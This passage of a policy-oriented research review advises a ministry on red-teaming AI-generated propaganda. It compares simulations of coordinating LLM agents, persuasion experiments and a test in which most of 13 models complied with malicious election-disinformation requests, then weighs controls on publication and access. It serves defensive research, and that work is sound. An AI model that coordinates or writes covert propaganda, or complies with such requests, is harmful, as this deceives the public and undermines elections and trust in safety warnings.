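*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller simulation at the University of Southern California (USC), in which 10 AI operators promoted a candidate and a hashtag to 40 simulated users. Ordinary users reshared the average operator post 0.75 times when operators knew only their goal, 1.02 times when they also knew who their teammates were, and 1.19 times when they also voted regularly on a joint strategy. Most measures of coordination rose sharply once operators knew their teammates,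 and the votes added little. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the candidate was fictitious and that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

| | IO Factory | Capture the Narrative | USC simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated audience | 10,000 users in the main tests | 4,000 citizens | 40 users |
| Attackers | 1,000 AI operators | 108 student teams with bots | 10 AI operators |
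| Comparison | 13 matched runs without operators | One reported re-run without bots | Three levels of coordination |
| Main outcome | Attitudes | Votes | Coordination, resharing and use of a hashtag |

Orlando and colleagues did not measure opinions or votes, and they note that using a hashtag does not necessarily mean endorsing the campaign. They also ran each setting only three times, with a single language model. Their study is therefore better evidence about how AI accounts can coordinate than about how persuasive they can be.

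### What a swing among simulated voters can show

The organisers of Capture the Narrative concluded that the students' misinformation had changed the election result. That is true inside the simulation, but the 1.78% does not measure what one campaign could achieve, because the organisers assigned teams alternately to the two candidates and the re-run removed both opposing campaigns. If Hawthorne's bots had won him 10 points and Castillo's had won her 8, removing both would have shifted the result by only 2. The ministry is worried about a single foreign campaign, so it would need a run in which only one side has bots.

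The swing could also be partly chance. If it refers to the share of all votes, 1.78% is about 71 of the 4,000 citizens. If every citizen decided by tossing a coin, two runs without bots would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. Most citizens presumably had firmer preferences, which would make chance differences smaller. But they also read one another's posts, so a chance event early on could spread and make the differences larger. The organisers could check this by repeating both versions several times, as Olejnik and colleagues did.

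Even a reliable swing may be far larger than a real electorate would show. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) used 20,000 simulated users to recreate Facebook's experiment with voting messages, and found effects about ten times as large as in the real experiment. The researchers think the original may have missed some of the real effect, but they also accept that messages have more effect in an isolated simulation than among the distractions of ordinary life. The ministry could not correct for this by dividing its own result by ten, because the exaggeration could be different for another message or model.

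The evidence is better for using language models to predict which of several messages will work best. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Models were less reliable on sensitive subjects such as gender and ethnicity, which are common themes in propaganda.

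Predicting the result of an experiment is also easier than simulating thousands of people who influence one another. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes models that capture how people tend to behave but still fail to reproduce experimental effects in groups. Simulated answers can match the human average and still underrepresent minority opinions. This would be a serious flaw in the flood study if the foreign campaign worked mainly on a small group that already distrusted the authorities.

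*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and try out studies in advance, but not to replace field experiments. The ministry could first check its simulator against an experiment whose result it knows, such as the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. If the simulated users moved by 0.3 standard deviations instead of 0.034, the ministry would know not to trust the size of the simulator's other effects. The test experiment has to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model may simply reproduce the published result.

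### Reusing propaganda that is already public

To learn how real people respond, researchers have to show them some material. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had exposed as covert propaganda, probably from Iran or Russia. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three new articles on each topic.

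In December 2021, 8,221 US adults rated their agreement with the main claims of four topics without reading about them, to provide a comparison. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims. Without reading an article, 24.4% agreed with a claim, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles had failed to make the intended claim. Excluding those two articles raised agreement to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the rate for the originals.

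Comparing AI-written messages with real propaganda, rather than invented messages, would show the ministry whether AI writes as persuasively as the people who already do this work. The benchmark may be low, though, because the researchers could use only detected campaigns, and more skilful propagandists may have escaped notice. Only 38.7% of readers found the original articles trustworthy.

Old propaganda can still harm participants. Each person read two articles, for a total of about 16,400 readings. An increase in agreement of around 20 percentage points implies that more than 3,000 of those readings led someone to agree with a claim they would not otherwise have accepted, and several of the claims were false or debatable. At the end, the researchers told participants that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information, but they did not report measuring beliefs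 again afterward. This general notice resembles the standard debriefings that Clayton and colleagues found weak against political claims, so the ministry should correct each false claim separately.

The study also created new propaganda by having GPT-3 write articles. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) avoided this by studying DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site had mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when its operators began using AI to rewrite them. The researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 Americans.

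Both sets of articles increased readers' agreement with their claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The site's daily output had risen to 2.4 times its earlier level. AI therefore seems to have let the operators publish much more without making each article noticeably worse.

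Wack and colleagues had less control because they studied a real campaign. The operators had also changed which outlets they took stories from, and may have made other changes that outsiders could not see. The study did not report an equivalence test on persuasiveness, so it does not rule out that AI made the articles somewhat less persuasive. The method's main limitation is that it can only be used to study what propagandists have already done. The ministry could use it to study last year's campaign against flood warnings in another country, but not a new kind of campaign.

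### Controls on the material

Inventing the place and the people makes leaked test messages much less useful as propaganda. A post attacking the fictional Victor Hawthorne would need rewriting before it could hurt a real politician, whereas a post from IO Factory attacking public institutions might need no changes. But a test set in a fictional valley could overstate the danger, because participants have no experience of the place. Residents of a real valley remember whether the last flood warning was accurate, and that memory may protect them from lies about the next one.

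The audience must also be fictional. Orlando and colleagues invented their candidate but based their simulated users' profiles on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. They nevertheless describe the study in their ethics statement as using only simulated agents and synthetic data. The ministry should build its profiles from population statistics, although such profiles will miss some of the odd combinations of opinions that real people hold.

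A red team can also test the parts of a campaign without putting them together. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) did this at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. They divided an operation into four writing tasks and tested 13 models on each. They first counted how often the models complied with 2,200 malicious requests. Only three models explicitly refused more than 10% of any set of requests.

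Then 2,340 people in the UK tried to tell AI-written texts from human-written ones. For nine of the 13 models, they judged more than half of the texts to be human-written. Texts from two models passed as human-written more often than those people had actually written. Some of the AI texts accused a real member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, but the researchers removed the name before showing the texts to anyone and have never disclosed it. Participants knew from the start that the content was fictional.

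This is a good way to find out what models can write, but it provides little evidence about how a whole campaign would work. Text that passes as human may still persuade nobody. A message that seems natural on its own may look suspicious when dozens of accounts post something similar. The study may also have underestimated how easily AI writing passes unnoticed, because participants were looking for it and residents glancing at their phones would not be.

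The ministry should run its simulation on computers with no connection to the internet, so that a mistake in the settings cannot send an agent's posts to real people. The simulation will then lack the platform's actual recommendation system, its moderators and everything that people hear elsewhere, which can distort the result in either direction. In the recreation of Facebook's experiment, the lack of distractions probably exaggerated the direct effect of a message, while the lack of offline conversations hid some of the ways it could have spread.

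The ministry can limit access inside the red team as well as outside it. The people who write the messages do not need to see how well each one did, and the analysts can work with message numbers instead of the text, so that nobody has both a message and its score. But an analyst who cannot read the messages will not notice if the most successful one was merely confusing, or if it made a different claim from the one in the questionnaire. Someone outside the team should read a random sample to catch such errors.

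Red team members keep what they have learned even when access to the files is restricted. After Capture the Narrative, half of the students who answered a survey agreed that building a bot for the platform had been easy. Respondents also expressed less guilt, shame and anxiety about spreading misinformation than before, and were no more confident that they could spot bots. Only 83 students completed the second survey, compared with 256 for the first, and they had been deceiving software in a game. Still, the exercise may affect the ministry's red team, so the ministry should debrief them too. Vassar and colleagues plan to add a defensive phase in which teams hunt for one another's bots.

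Deleting the messages, target lists and operators' instructions after the test gives the strongest protection, including against later misuse by the ministry itself, but it also prevents anyone from checking the work. IO Factory's main scientific advantage is that a researcher can trace a change in attitude back to the post that caused it, and deletion would destroy that link. The ministry could have an outside custodian keep a sealed copy for a year, so that auditors could investigate doubts about the result, and then delete it. If the test involved real participants, the ministry must keep what they saw at least until it has corrected every false claim and dealt with complaints.

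Before publication, someone should consider how outsiders could use the report. Stanford's ethics board reviewed the study by Goldstein and colleagues for risks to participants, and a separate board specialising in AI considered the risks to society. The ministry also needs a review of risks to society and should not use a national security exclusion to avoid it.

Such a review can damage the science if reviewers remove details that readers need to judge the result. It also gives the ministry an excuse to suppress findings that embarrass it, such as evidence that its own warnings are hard to tell from fakes. The ministry should therefore commit in advance to publishing the main result by a fixed date, and let reviewers withhold materials but not conclusions.

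Developers and platforms should hear about a serious weakness before the public does. Researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The ministry could do the same, but only after it has finished its measurements. If a developer knew about the test beforehand, it could train the model to refuse the test's requests without making it refuse similar ones. Notifying the developer also makes the test harder to replicate, because the developer may change the model before another team tries to repeat the test. The report should therefore record exactly which version the red team used.

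Many findings about influence have no simple fix. Updating one model will not stop AI accounts from coordinating, since an attacker can use another. Platforms can do more. Ballon reports that the USC researchers suggested platforms look at how accounts behave together, for instance whether accounts with no obvious connection keep sharing the same content. But Ballon also reports that one of the researchers, Luca Luceri, warned that removing bots could reduce a platform's count of active users, which may discourage it from acting. A fixed publication date gives the platform a reason not to delay.

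### The dispute over publication

Researchers have released much of the material from most published studies in this field. Goldstein and colleagues posted their data and replication code, and Wack and colleagues put all 20 of their articles in a public repository. Williams and colleagues released their 2,200 requests, and Orlando and colleagues released their code and an interactive display of the simulated campaign. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind released study materials. The AI Security Institute published code from its persuasion research but withheld most of the conversations from its contest between AI and human experts.

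Openness lets other researchers find mistakes and build on earlier work. They could not check the Zurich team's Reddit paper for mistakes because it was unpublished. Wack and colleagues largely reused Goldstein's measure of persuasion, so readers can compare a laboratory test of AI propaganda with a test of AI propaganda from a real campaign.

Defenders also need material to practise on. In *Anecdoctoring*, a study led from Microsoft Research, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that bad actors could use their method to produce misinformation adapted to local cultures. They released the code anyway, as part of free software for red teams, so that others could test more models in more languages and places. This argument is reasonable where defenders have fewer resources than attackers. A hostile government can pay for its own tools, but a fact-checking group in a small country may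 have no other way to find out how a model behaves in its language.

Goldstein and colleagues defend publication by arguing that propagandists probably already know what language models can do. That justifies publishing the general finding, which almost every propagandist would have heard by December 2026. It does not justify publishing everything, because an attacker may know that AI can write persuasive messages without knowing which of 500 messages will work best on anxious parents in one valley.

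The best evidence for withholding such details is that the AI Security Institute's researchers could use the scores in an archive of conversations to make a small model more persuasive. The Alan Turing Institute's requests are much less dangerous, since most of the models complied with plain requests that anyone could have written.

Simulators are harder to judge because the danger grows with their accuracy. An attacker could use one to rehearse a campaign, but the rehearsal will not help much if the simulator's scores predict real persuasion poorly. Evidence of accuracy therefore gives the ministry reason both to trust its simulator and to be more careful about releasing it. A decision to publish the code in 2026 should not automatically apply to an improved version two years later.

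### Controlled access

The ministry does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could divide its material according to how much each part would help an attacker:

| Material | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Design, questionnaires, average results and analysis code | Everyone |
| A few example messages about fictional places, without scores | Everyone |
| A larger set of messages, without scores | Developers, platforms and approved researchers who build defences |
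| Messages with scores | Approved researchers, in a secure facility |
| Target lists and instructions for running the campaign | Auditors only, until deletion |

National statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure facilities. A similar office could hold the scored messages. Researchers would analyse them there and take away tables of results after staff had checked that the tables contained no messages. Researchers could then find errors in the ministry's calculations without obtaining a collection of tested propaganda.

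A second team could follow the public design and have a model write its own messages under the same controls. This would test whether the finding holds with different messages, which repeating a calculation cannot do. Finding a similar effect this way would be more convincing than finding it again with the original texts, because the first result might have depended on a few unusually good ones. But every such repeat creates more propaganda, so the second team should have to explain what decision its result would inform.

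Applying for controlled access takes time, and a student or a foreign researcher may not qualify. An approved researcher can also remember a good argument and write it down later. The most serious risk is that the ministry will approve its friends and refuse its critics. To prevent this, the office that holds the material should decide who gets access, publish its reasons for each refusal and hear appeals. It should also review the restrictions every year, because some messages will become outdated and harmless, while others may become more dangerous if an election or a flood approaches.
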